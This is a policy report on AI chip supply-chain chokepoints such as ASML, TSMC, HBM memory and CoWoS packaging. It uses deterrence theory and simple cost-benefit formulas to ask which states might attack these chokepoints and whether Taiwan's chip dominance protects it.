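# Deterring attacks on AI chip supply chains

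## What could be attacked, and what does it mean to deter an attack?

The AI chip supply chain is everything needed to make and use AI chips, from design software, machines and materials to factories, packaging plants and data centres. It provides compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI systems. At several steps, called chokepoints, one firm or one country does nearly all the work, and others could not soon take over. A state could attack a chokepoint to set back a rival's AI projects, armed forces or economy. Because most of the world buys from the same few suppliers, the damage would spread well beyond the rival. Deterring such an attack means preventing it by changing what the attacker expects to gain or lose.

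### From design software to data centre

Nvidia designs chips for training large AI models, such as the B200, but owns no factories. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors that a factory can print. Three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold over 85% of the EDA market (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026, *EDA Market Primer*). Switching vendors is slow because each tool's output feeds the next over a design cycle of one to two years, so replacing an early tool means rerunning every later step. When one chip company buys another and moves all its engineers to the same vendor's tools, the change takes two or three years. A new vendor would need far longer to build competing tools. Mentor Graphics, the largest vendor of the late 1980s, tried to rewrite its software from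 scratch, delivered it years late and never regained its lead.

An attacker can do less damage to chip-design software than to anything later in the chain, because customers keep copies on their own computers that would survive a strike on the vendor's offices. But most licences now run for a fixed term, so a government that can order the vendor to stop renewing them can end customers' access to the software.

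A fab is the factory that prints the design, building the chip up in layers on a silicon wafer. The finest layers require EUV lithography, which prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. According to the OECD, the AI accelerators in cloud data centres are among the products that need it. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes commercial EUV machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. ASML warns investors in its *Strategic report* for 2025 that the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is its only source of lenses and mirrors, and that a long stoppage there would in effect put ASML out of business.

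The best evidence on how long it would take to replace ASML comes from China, where export controls have kept out every EUV machine since 2019. Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of commercial-scale Chinese machines, based on ASML's history. ASML shipped its first EUV tool in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with its machines only in 2019. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports similar doubts among experts that China can build a viable machine within a decade. ASML's customers and surviving staff would start from a much better position than China did, so a decade is probably near the upper end of the time they would need. The loss would also affect chip production gradually, since the machines already in fabs would keep working as long as spare parts and service engineers were available.

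Losing the fabs themselves would disrupt chip supply immediately. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms design. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, it makes nearly every AI chip in the world, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at 72.5%, far ahead of Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. When assessing the risk of attack, though, where the chips are made matters more than which company makes them. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store, are made in Taiwan.

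TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020, began production there in 2024, and by early 2026 had one of six planned fabs running. Four years is therefore a fair guess for a single new fab in peacetime, when TSMC's engineers are available and its suppliers are operating. TrendForce expects the United States to hold about 28% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030, according to the trade site SemiMedia. Intel and Samsung can already make chips of the newest generation, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but leading-edge capacity is short everywhere, and Nvidia would have to redo much of a design to suit another firm's process. There is no precedent for all of Taiwan's fabs stopping together, but most of a decade seems a more realistic guess than four years for replacing their capacity.

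Fabs also need materials, and China often controls the supply. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, and that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Qatar supplied 34% of the world's helium, which fabs need for their cleanrooms, until the war in Iran halted Qatari production in 2026. New sources of such materials can take a long time to develop. Japan spent about 15 years reducing its dependence on Chinese minerals.

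Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive type of memory that only three firms make in quantity, sit next to the B200's processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) reports that SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimate that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Which of the two leads hardly matters to an attacker, because both are South Korean firms that do much of their HBM production at home.

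Memory makers have almost no spare capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, the industry shipped only about 4% more conventional and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured in bits, while its revenue was nearly five times that of a year before. Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory fabs to open only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), and a replacement for a lost fab would open later still. Buyers also can't quickly switch to another supplier's part, because they have to approve it first. SK hynix, the market leader, lost months in 2026 when signal timing problems delayed customers' approval of its newest generation of HBM.

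Packaging joins processor and memory. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than an ordinary package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies this step as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, so a stoppage would affect AI chips almost entirely. TSMC plans a CoWoS line in Arizona, with trial production no earlier than 2028. Until a line like this opens, AI chips made in Arizona will still depend on Taiwan for packaging.

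The finished chips go into servers in data centres. No single firm or country controls this step. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held roughly three-fifths of the world's cloud computing market in 2025, but their machines are spread over many sites, and the United States alone has more than 4,000 data centres. However, a single AI campus can hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so one site may matter a great deal to one company. A large data centre takes roughly one to three years to build. Connecting it to power can take longer than constructing the building, because makers of large transformers often quote two years or more for delivery. If a data centre were destroyed, its chips would perhaps be the slowest part to replace, because its owner would have to wait for new ones along with every other buyer. Data centres also rely on undersea cables to carry traffic abroad, but repair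 ships usually mend a cut cable within weeks.

### Four kinds of hostile act

The harshest attack a state could make on this supply chain is to invade or blockade a territory that contains a large part of it, most obviously Taiwan. A blockade would stop chips from leaving and fuel, chemicals and spare parts from arriving, even if no fab were damaged.

In an open strike, the attacker hits a particular site with missiles, drones or bombs and makes little effort to hide. The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia are examples.

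Covert saboteurs target the same sites but hide their identity, or even the fact that an attack took place. They may damage a site physically, through an insider or an arsonist, or use a cyberattack to stop machines or corrupt their work. ASML lists sabotage, cyberattacks and blockades among the dangers to its suppliers.

A government can cut off a rival's supply without physically damaging anything, by forbidding its firms to sell the rival a material, machine or program, as China has done with gallium and germanium. Whether this counts as an attack or as ordinary policy depends a good deal on who is speaking. The United States pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from China, and Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, credits an earlier American denial of chip technology with crippling the Soviet Union's ability to build precision weapons. The Chinese government could reasonably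 put both American actions in the same category as its own mineral controls.

This report does not cover theft. ASML has accused a former engineer of passing its trade secrets to China, and the loss may have been serious, but a stolen design leaves the owner's factory running. The report also leaves out ordinary accidents and market failures, though they have caused most chip shortages so far, including those after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and the Covid-19 pandemic. The helium shortage of 2026 is a borderline case. A war caused it, but it could affect chipmakers without anyone targeting them, and a threat can hardly deter harm that the attacker never had in mind.

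### Punishment, denial and entanglement

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to retaliate. For example, European governments could announce that they would answer any sabotage of ASML with sanctions on the attacker's own chip companies. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. If a country stores several years' worth of gallium, China has little reason to stop exports, because the country's fabs would keep working.

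In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye, writing about cyberattacks, added entanglement, in which the attacker's own dependence on what it would damage discourages the attack. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025. They cannot buy EUV machines, but they buy older models in large numbers, so a Chinese attack that closed ASML would hurt China's chipmakers even if no one retaliated. The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects Taiwan from attack. It rests partly on entanglement and partly on the hope that countries that need the chips would defend Taiwan.

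Once an attack has happened, the threat of punishment has failed, and carrying it out may only add to the victim's losses. The attacker knows this, and the threat's credibility is how strongly the attacker believes the victim would carry it out anyway. Governments try to raise credibility by committing themselves in advance, with treaties, troops in the path of an invasion, or public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking on deterrence, examined this weakness in threats of punishment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966).

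Schelling also saw that a threat implies a promise not to punish those who comply. A warning to stop or be shot only works on people who think they will not be shot if they stop. Assurance is an attacker's confidence that it will not be punished if it holds back. Chip policy makes assurance harder to give because states cut off supplies for many reasons at once. If Chinese leaders expect export controls to keep tightening whatever they do about Taiwan, the threat of export controls gives them little reason for restraint.

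Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, well enough to act on it. A missile usually leaves little doubt about who fired it, but a contaminated batch of wafers or a fire in a chemical store might be sabotage or an accident. ASML concedes in its risk report that it may sometimes be unaware of a security incident or its full extent. The standard of proof also varies. An intelligence service may be sure in a week, while allies who would have to join sanctions want evidence they can show their voters.

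Snyder described the attacker's reasoning as a calculation of risk, and a simple version shows how the pieces fit. Let *p* be the chance that the attack achieves its aim and *G* the worth of that aim to the attacker. Let *E* be the attacker's own loss from the damage (entanglement) and *C* the cost of the punishment. Let *q* be the chance of punishment after an attack, and *r* the chance of suffering the same punishment without one. Attacking then looks better than holding back when

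*pG* > *E* + (*q* − *r*)*C*.

The chance *q* is itself a product: the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, multiplied by the chance that it then acts.

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* and *C* are each 100, *E* is 20 and *p* is 0.6, so the attack is worth 60. If the strike is open, the victim is certain to know who did it. If the victim then has a 50% chance of retaliating, and the attacker faces no risk of punishment without an attack, the right-hand side is 20 + 50 = 70, and the attacker holds back. If the attacker can do the same damage covertly, with only a 40% chance of exposure, the right-hand side falls to 20 + 20 = 40, and the attack goes ahead. Poor assurance can weaken deterrence just as much. If the strike is open but the attacker has a 30% chance of being punished even if it does not attack, the right-hand side is again 40. Denial helps in every case. If spare capacity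 and stockpiles cut the chance of success to 0.3, the attack is worth only 30, which is too little to justify either the open strike or the covert one. At 0.1, an attack would not be worthwhile even if the victim could never identify the attacker, because the gain of 10 is smaller than the attacker's own loss of 20.

The formula assumes that governments are calmer and better informed about the odds than they are. It also gives inaction a value of zero, apart from the risk of undeserved punishment. But a state that believes it will soon lose something important by waiting may attack on terms it would otherwise reject.

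### Why a quiet decade proves little

If no state sabotages ASML in the next ten years, that alone won't show whether threats of retaliation worked. There may have been no government that wanted to sabotage it, or one that did but lacked the means, feared for its own supply of machines, or was still waiting.

Years without an attack are weak evidence that a deterrent works. If the chance of an attack without any deterrent were 2% a year, ten years would pass without one about 82% of the time. A deterrent that halved the yearly risk would be a considerable success, but it would raise that figure only to about 90%. Ten years without an attack are thus only about 1.1 times as likely with the deterrent as without it, which should barely move anyone who was unsure whether it works. China has not invaded Taiwan since TSMC became important, but it also did not invade between 1949 and TSMC's founding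 in 1987, so something other than chips can evidently prevent an invasion.

Scholars have tried to do better by studying only crises in which an attack seemed likely. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state tried to protect another by threatening a possible attacker, and they judged that deterrence had succeeded in more than half. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined the cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990) and rejected most of them, often because they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack. Historians cannot agree on which crises were tests of deterrence even with open archives, so confident claims about chip factories, where the relevant files are still secret, deserve considerable suspicion.

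An attack is more informative than the absence of one, but it shows only that whatever threats existed did not stop that attacker from hitting that target. Comparing cases can also suggest what restrains an attacker. If it hits poorly protected sites and spares well-protected ones of equal value, denial is a plausible reason. If it strikes openly at countries that cannot retaliate and only covertly at those that can, fear of punishment probably played some part.

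## Who would gain from an attack, and who would lose?

The inequality in the previous section used one number for the chance of punishment. Splitting that number into attribution and retaliation makes it easier to see which states would gain from attacking part of the chip supply chain. The value of an attack is then

*p* × *G* − *S* − *a* × *r* × *H*.

As before, *p* is the chance of success and *G* is what success is worth. *S*, previously *E*, is the harm the attacker does to itself. *a* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, *r* is the chance that someone then retaliates, and *H* is the harm from retaliation. Earlier, *r* stood for the chance of undeserved punishment, which now counts among the drawbacks of holding back. The attack is worthwhile for the attacker if the result is greater than the value of holding back, which is zero to begin with.

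A hypothetical attacker with *p* = 0.6, *G* = 100, *S* = 20, *a* = 0.9, *r* = 0.5 and *H* = 60 has an expected gain of 60. Subtracting 20 for self-harm and 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 27 for expected retaliation leaves 13, so the attacker expects a net gain. Changing one value at a time, the result falls to −7 if better defences cut *p* to 0.4, and to −3.2 if commitments from the victim's allies raise *r* to 0.8. It rises to 28 if the attacker has built up its own supplies and *S* is only 5. In the original example, the attacker would expect a net loss if *p* fell below 0.47 or *r* rose above about 0.74, and a government could easily misjudge either value by more than those margins.

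The formula assumes that a failed attack wins nothing, which understates what some attackers would lose. Bloomberg Economics (2026) points out that a failed invasion of Taiwan would be a catastrophe for the Chinese Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. If failure meant a further loss of 40 for the invented attacker, the 40% chance of failure would subtract another 16, turning the 13 into −3.

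### When waiting looks worse

Holding back is worth zero only if the attacker expects things to stay as they are. If it sees a 30% chance of losing something worth 50 over the next few years unless it acts, holding back is worth −15. Both of the attacks that defences or allies had made unattractive, at −7 and −3.2, then look better than doing nothing, even though the defences and allies are as strong as before.

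Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, judges that Xi Jinping would probably use force if he thought Taiwan was separating permanently with American support, even if he expected heavy casualties. She writes this in her introduction to *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), a study of what China would lose in a failed attack. Fear of a rival's lead in AI could also drive a state to attack despite expecting heavy losses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, so such fears evidently don't always lead to an attack.

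An attacker may also hold back because it expects to be stronger later. If its forces are improving and *p* will be 0.7 next year, the same attack will then be worth 23, which is a good reason not to settle for 13 now. China seems to have reasons both to wait and to act soon. Bloomberg Economics describes armed forces that are steadily gaining on the United States, which makes waiting attractive, and a Taiwanese public that is drifting away from the mainland, which makes waiting riskier. Other governments can influence the second pressure more easily than the first. A believable American promise not to support Taiwanese independence would raise the value of holding back, even with no additional weapons.

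### What a war or a blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of the world's output. In a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the consultancy McKinsey examined the narrower question of what would happen if the supply of chips from Taiwan stopped. The New York Times reporter Mickle published the report's main figures in 2026 in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

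Estimated fall in GDP, in per cent (Bloomberg's figures are for the first year):

| Economy | Bloomberg Economics: war | Bloomberg Economics: blockade | Industry report from Mickle: chips cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40 | 12.5 | – |
| South Korea | 23 | – | – |
| Japan | 14.7 | – | – |
| China | 11 | 8.9 | 16 |
| European Union | 10.9 | – | – |
| India | 8 | – | – |
| United States | 6.6 | 3.2 | 11 |
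| United Kingdom | 6.1 | – | – |
| World | 9.6 | 5.3 | – |

The war scenario assumes that the United States fights, that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, and that neither side strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. For simplicity, Bloomberg's analysts assume the war lasts a full year, though they think a few months is more plausible. Trade between the United States and China stops, America's allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China responds in proportion. The 40% loss for Taiwan is also an assumption, based on losses in other modern wars.

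The analysts assume that the world loses 62% of its capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of its capacity for less advanced ones, and that China stops exporting its own chips. They treat a chip as a "golden screw", a part without which the whole production line stops. Output of advanced electronics outside China therefore falls by 75%, and output in other industries that use chips falls by 65%. Inside China the shortfall is only 30%, because China keeps the chips it makes. Shipping disruption and a financial shock the size of the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine add to the damage.

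The blockade scenario is milder. Advanced electronics lose 60% of output, industries that use older chips lose 30%, and the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods. The blockade again lasts a year, although the analysts expect it to end much sooner.

The result depends heavily on how well factories could work around missing chips. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the loss to the world in a war would exceed 15%, though stockpiles would reduce it. The American figure is probably too low, because it leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, and most of the stock market crash that would follow the loss of AI chips. The 62% also looks low compared with the Stimson Center's estimate that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, perhaps because the 62% covers a wider range of chips. For AI chips alone, the loss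 would be close to total.

McKinsey estimates larger losses than Bloomberg even though its scenario involves no war, which is another sign that these estimates are rough. McKinsey's report may also overstate the losses, because it was encouraged by Biden administration officials who wanted chip companies to leave Taiwan. Yet both sources estimate that China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States would. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 led the International Monetary Fund to warn of a possible global recession, and a Taiwan crisis would be much worse, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

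None of these figures can be used directly as *S* in the formula. Bloomberg's 11% for China includes trade it would lose to other countries' retaliation, which belongs under *H*. The 8.9% for a blockade is closer to pure self-harm, since most of it comes from missing chips.

### China's prize and China's bill

China would gain Taiwan itself. The fabs are a secondary prize and might not survive the fighting. Every Chinese leader since Mao has made unification a central goal. Outsiders can't put a dollar value on that goal, but they can calculate how high the value would have to be to justify an attack. Suppose Xi accepted McKinsey's estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would cost China $2.8 trillion, and gave an invasion a 60% chance of success. The attack would be worthwhile only if he valued unification at more than about $4.7 trillion, before counting sanctions or deaths. That is about $3,300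 for each Chinese citizen, which is a lot of money but a conceivable amount to spend on a national cause.

In 2021, executives at American chip companies doubted that Xi would take Taiwan, because it would wreck China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told them that states do seize territory even when it does them great harm. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest, in the economic chapter of Glaser and colleagues, think China would start a major war only if its leaders were already so committed that the economic cost was secondary.

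Wright and Vest expect economic costs to restrain China much more in a minor conflict, such as a few weeks of stopping ships bound for Taiwanese ports. China's aim would be limited, so *G* would be small. Exports make up 20% of China's GDP and support about 13% of its jobs, and the collapse of the property market has left the economy more dependent on them than it was five years ago. In 2024, 33% of China's imports and 16% of its exports went through the Taiwan Strait, according to *Troubled Straits*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

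But a short blockade might cost China very little. Taiwan makes 48% of its electricity from natural gas and reportedly keeps less than two weeks' supply. Wright and Vest say manufacturers' stocks of chips would last several weeks, and McKinsey thought the largest American technology companies could carry on for several months. Taiwan could therefore start losing power before factories elsewhere, including China's, ran short of chips. Ships could sail round the east of the island for little extra fuel. In the invented example, *S* might be nearer 5 than 20. Wright and Vest conclude that China has a strong incentive to move fast, extract concessions and calm things down before anyone organises a response. Their remedy is to prolong the standoff while denying China what it wants, since China's costs rise sharply once investors start to expect a real war.

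Entanglement protects Taiwan better against a long disruption than a short one. A short disruption would also require the least resolve from China's leaders.

### The United States, Taiwan and the suppliers

The United States would gain almost nothing by damaging Taiwan's fabs in peacetime and would lose most of its supply of AI chips. Its hostile acts against the chain have been export controls, which cost it some sales. The United States affects China's calculation mainly through *r*.

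American dependence on Taiwan gives Washington a reason to intervene, but intervening would be expensive too. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost the United States 3.2% of GDP in the first year, and that a war would cost about twice as much, 6.6%, in addition to the deaths. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that chips can't justify a war with a nuclear-armed China, and worries that TSMC's investment of about a quarter of a trillion dollars in American plants could draw the country into one. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, an essay from Columbia University, argues that American credibility now depends on willingness to accept losses for a long time, for instance to break a blockade. Chinese planners can read the same arguments, and Donald Trump's suggestion in 2024 that Taiwan should "pay insurance" for its defence probably lowered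 their estimate of *r*.

Taiwan loses the most in every scenario. It can do little to change how much China values unification, so its best course is to lower *p* with stronger defences and to keep *S* and *r* high. Mickle describes an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first, which helps Taiwan by keeping other countries dependent on it. American officials want to reduce that dependence, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has set a goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States.

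The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply the machines, materials and memory, would gain little from a physical attack on anyone else's part of the chain. Samsung might pick up some of TSMC's customers after a war, but that gain would be small compared with a 23% fall in South Korea's output. Supplier countries can also disrupt the chain by cutting off exports. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of chipmaking materials whose supply it dominated, and South Korean firms responded by finding new suppliers.

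The three countries can reduce China's gain from seizing the fabs. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy site, a TSMC able to work entirely from Taiwanese inputs would invite invasion, since China could capture the fabs and jump to the technological frontier. TSMC needs machines, parts and materials from abroad, so China could not run the captured fabs for long if foreign suppliers refused to serve it. The argument is convincing about the value of the fabs, but it does not apply to the value of unification, which is most of *G*.

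These countries would probably be more willing to join in retaliation as well if a conflict had already gone further. About 28% of Japan's trade and 22% of South Korea's passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to CSIS. In a full war they would lose much of that trade anyway, so sanctions would add little to their losses. In a two-week quarantine they would still have most of their trade with China to lose, so their threat to give it up would be harder to believe.

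### A weaker state with little to lose

A poor or isolated state with few AI chips has a very small *S*. It can't invade Taiwan, but it might damage a data centre or a supplier to hurt an enemy or gain leverage. Let its *p* be 0.5, its *G* 40 and its *S* 2. A great power can hit back at such a state with less fear of escalation, so let *r* be 0.8 and *H* 60. An open attack, with *a* at 0.9, is worth 20 − 2 − 43.2 = −25.2, so the state holds back. If it can cut the chance of attribution to 0.3, the same attack is worth 20 − 2 − 14.4 = 3.6.

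A state already at war with the victim has less to lose from an attack. If the victim is already bombing it, an attack on a data centre might bring only 10 units of additional harm, and even the open attack is then worth 10.8. Deterrence by punishment works badly against such a state, and entanglement hardly works at all. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed how much leverage a weaker country can gain by interrupting something that richer ones need.

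Such a state would still suffer if Taiwan's fabs stopped, because the resulting deep world recession would reduce demand for its exports. Damage to one company's data centre would not cause such a recession.

### Would the West's AI suffer more than China's?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) claims that an invasion of Taiwan would set back AI in the West far more than in China, and that it could turn the West's lead in AI chips into a decisive Chinese advantage. If so, destroying the fabs would itself help China in the AI race. The two claims need separate tests, because a country can lose far more new chips than its rival and still have far more chips in total.

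Comparisons of AI chip production usually use the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 880,000, less than 4% as many. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, while China's SMIC is taking over production of Huawei's. There is good evidence that the West would lose nearly all its new compute if Taiwan's fabs stopped. China would keep some of its own.

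Existing chips would still work, however. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, against about 20 million sold worldwide. Chinese companies rent about 1 million of China's total in data centres abroad, and could lose access to it in a war. That would leave about 1.8 million in China and 18 million elsewhere. Even if the rest of the world made no more chips, China would need nearly 19 years to close the gap at Huawei's 2026 rate of production, or more than four years if Huawei doubled its output every year. The calculation also understates the gap, because it leaves out much of the compute Nvidia is adding in 2026.

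Huawei's output might even fall. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026 use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will be gone by the end of the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But processors are of limited use without fast memory, so Epoch AI's estimates of the memory supply are the better guide for the next two years.

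China is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage soon after an invasion. It could more plausibly gain one over most of a decade, which is roughly how long replacing Taiwan's fabs might take, because old chips would wear out and China would have had years to expand its own chip production. A Chinese leader who wanted to win the AI race by destroying the fabs would have to wait years and count on Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona plants not replacing the lost output first.

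### Have export controls lowered China's stake?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, suggests that the restrictions may be weakening Taiwan's protection. A country that can't buy the fabs' chips has less to lose if the fabs are destroyed. In the invented example, cutting *S* from 20 to 5 more than doubled the value of attacking.

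*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) explains how such a change could become permanent. In its formal model, a dominant supplier's government forbids it to sell to a particular customer. The customer can then pay to adapt its production to a weaker supplier's goods, and the weaker supplier can pay to improve them. Both have already spent this money when the ban ends, so the customer returns only if the old supplier offers a low enough price. The dominant supplier can end up poorer, and the customer less dependent on it, than before the ban. This outcome requires a substitute that is already good enough to be worth the investment. The model also draws on Japan's 2019 restrictions, which concerned materials much easier to replace than TSMC's chips.

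Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. American policy is only part of the reason. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but Chinese companies waited months for permission to order it, and then got it only for particular institutions and uses (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*). China's government is deliberately reducing the country's dependence on American chips, and would probably continue even if Washington dropped its controls.

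The contrary case starts with China's reliance on foreign compute. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which only about 904,000 are Chinese-designed. Chinese buyers acquired another 460,000 legally and 452,000 by smuggling, and they rent the remaining million or so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives China a smaller share of the world's compute, just over 5%, but it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Without those, the two estimates roughly agree. Even some of the Chinese-designed chips came partly from Taiwan. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC, as well as memory from South Korea.

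Smuggling seems to have been substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds from trade records that China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion. Each smuggled or rented chip undermines the export controls, but it also gives China another reason to want TSMC's fabs intact. If the controls worked perfectly, China's AI companies would have nothing further to lose from an attack on the fabs.

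China has a stake only in the Taiwanese chips that reach it. People often cite the weakness of China's own chips as proof that it still needs Taiwan, but that weakness shows only how hard Taiwan's chips would be to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. This gap may even strengthen the motive to attack, if Chinese leaders come to see Taiwan's fabs as working mainly for their rival.

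The export controls may not have changed China's incentives much, mainly because AI chips are a small part of what China gets from Taiwan. Xiaomi, Vivo and Oppo build phones around processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek, and China's car, machinery and electronics industries would all suffer from a chip shortage. If AI chips account for 5 of the 20 units of self-harm in the invented example, and export controls have removed half of that, *S* falls to 17.5 and the value of an attack rises from 13 to 15.5. A rise of less than three percentage points in the chance of success would have the same effect.

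## Does the world's need for Taiwan's chips protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison introduced the term "silicon shield" in a newspaper column in September 2000 and developed the argument a year later in his book *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*. He was writing about electronics in general. According to Roger Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Addison argued that Taiwan's dominance of computer hardware gave the United States and other rich countries a strong reason to prevent an attack. Taiwan's chips were easier to replace then than now, because Intel and IBM could make chips at least as advanced as TSMC's.

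Two decades later, Taiwan's government had adopted the phrase. In a 2021 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, President Tsai Ing-wen called the chip industry "a 'silicon shield' that allows Taiwan to protect itself and others" from authoritarian governments' attempts to disrupt supply chains. Her claim was more modest than Addison's, because she did not say that chips would stop an invasion, though people often quote the essay as if she had. Her successor, Lai Ching-te, has suggested that other powers have their own incentive to prevent a conflict.

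By 2026, the debate was mostly about whether the United States was strengthening or eroding the protection Taiwan gets from the world's need for its chips. Opinions differ partly because that protection depends on both economic entanglement and the hope that other countries would intervene.

### China's need and America's need

China bought more than $100 billion of Taiwanese chips in 2021, and a war would cut off that supply. This dependence raises *S*, China's self-harm, in the formula from the previous section. The prospect that others would defend Taiwan raises *r*, the chance of retaliation.

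The same policy can push entanglement and America's reason to intervene in opposite directions. Export controls, for example, lower China's stake in Taiwan's chips a little but give America and its friends more to defend. If China learned to make all its own chips, entanglement would disappear, but the United States would have as much reason to intervene as before. If the United States moved enough chipmaking home, it would have less reason to intervene, even though China would still depend on Taiwan.

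It is hard to tell from history how much either mechanism has contributed. The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1954 until the end of 1979, and it sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in March 1996, when China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwanese ports. TSMC was then nine years old, and the world could have managed without it. The United States was therefore willing to intervene before the world relied on Taiwan's chips, and the chips may have added a lot to that willingness or very little.

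Some sceptics point to China's military exercises around Taiwan. The book chapter *Taiwan Strait and the Semiconductor Crisis* argues that China's reliance on Taiwanese chips has not stopped these aggressive drills, and that security and sovereignty usually outweigh economic ties. The drills are weak evidence for the second claim. They interrupt shipping for a few days at most and barely reduce China's chip supply, so its reliance on those chips gave it little reason to cancel them. They do show that the need for Taiwan's chips does not protect the island from pressure that leaves the fabs running.

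### What China could do with a captured fab

Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten (2026) think the usual account of entanglement puts too much weight on TSMC. In their War on the Rocks essay, *The Chain of Peace*, they argue that the network of suppliers behind TSMC is what deters an invasion.

Pham and Scholten contrast advanced chip fabs with the targets of older wars of conquest. Japan seized the oil fields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War because whoever held the wells could pump the oil. An advanced fab, however, depends on ASML's machines, mostly American design software, lasers from Germany and special chemicals from Japan. An army that captured the building would get none of these, and could not get them all by capturing one more country. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

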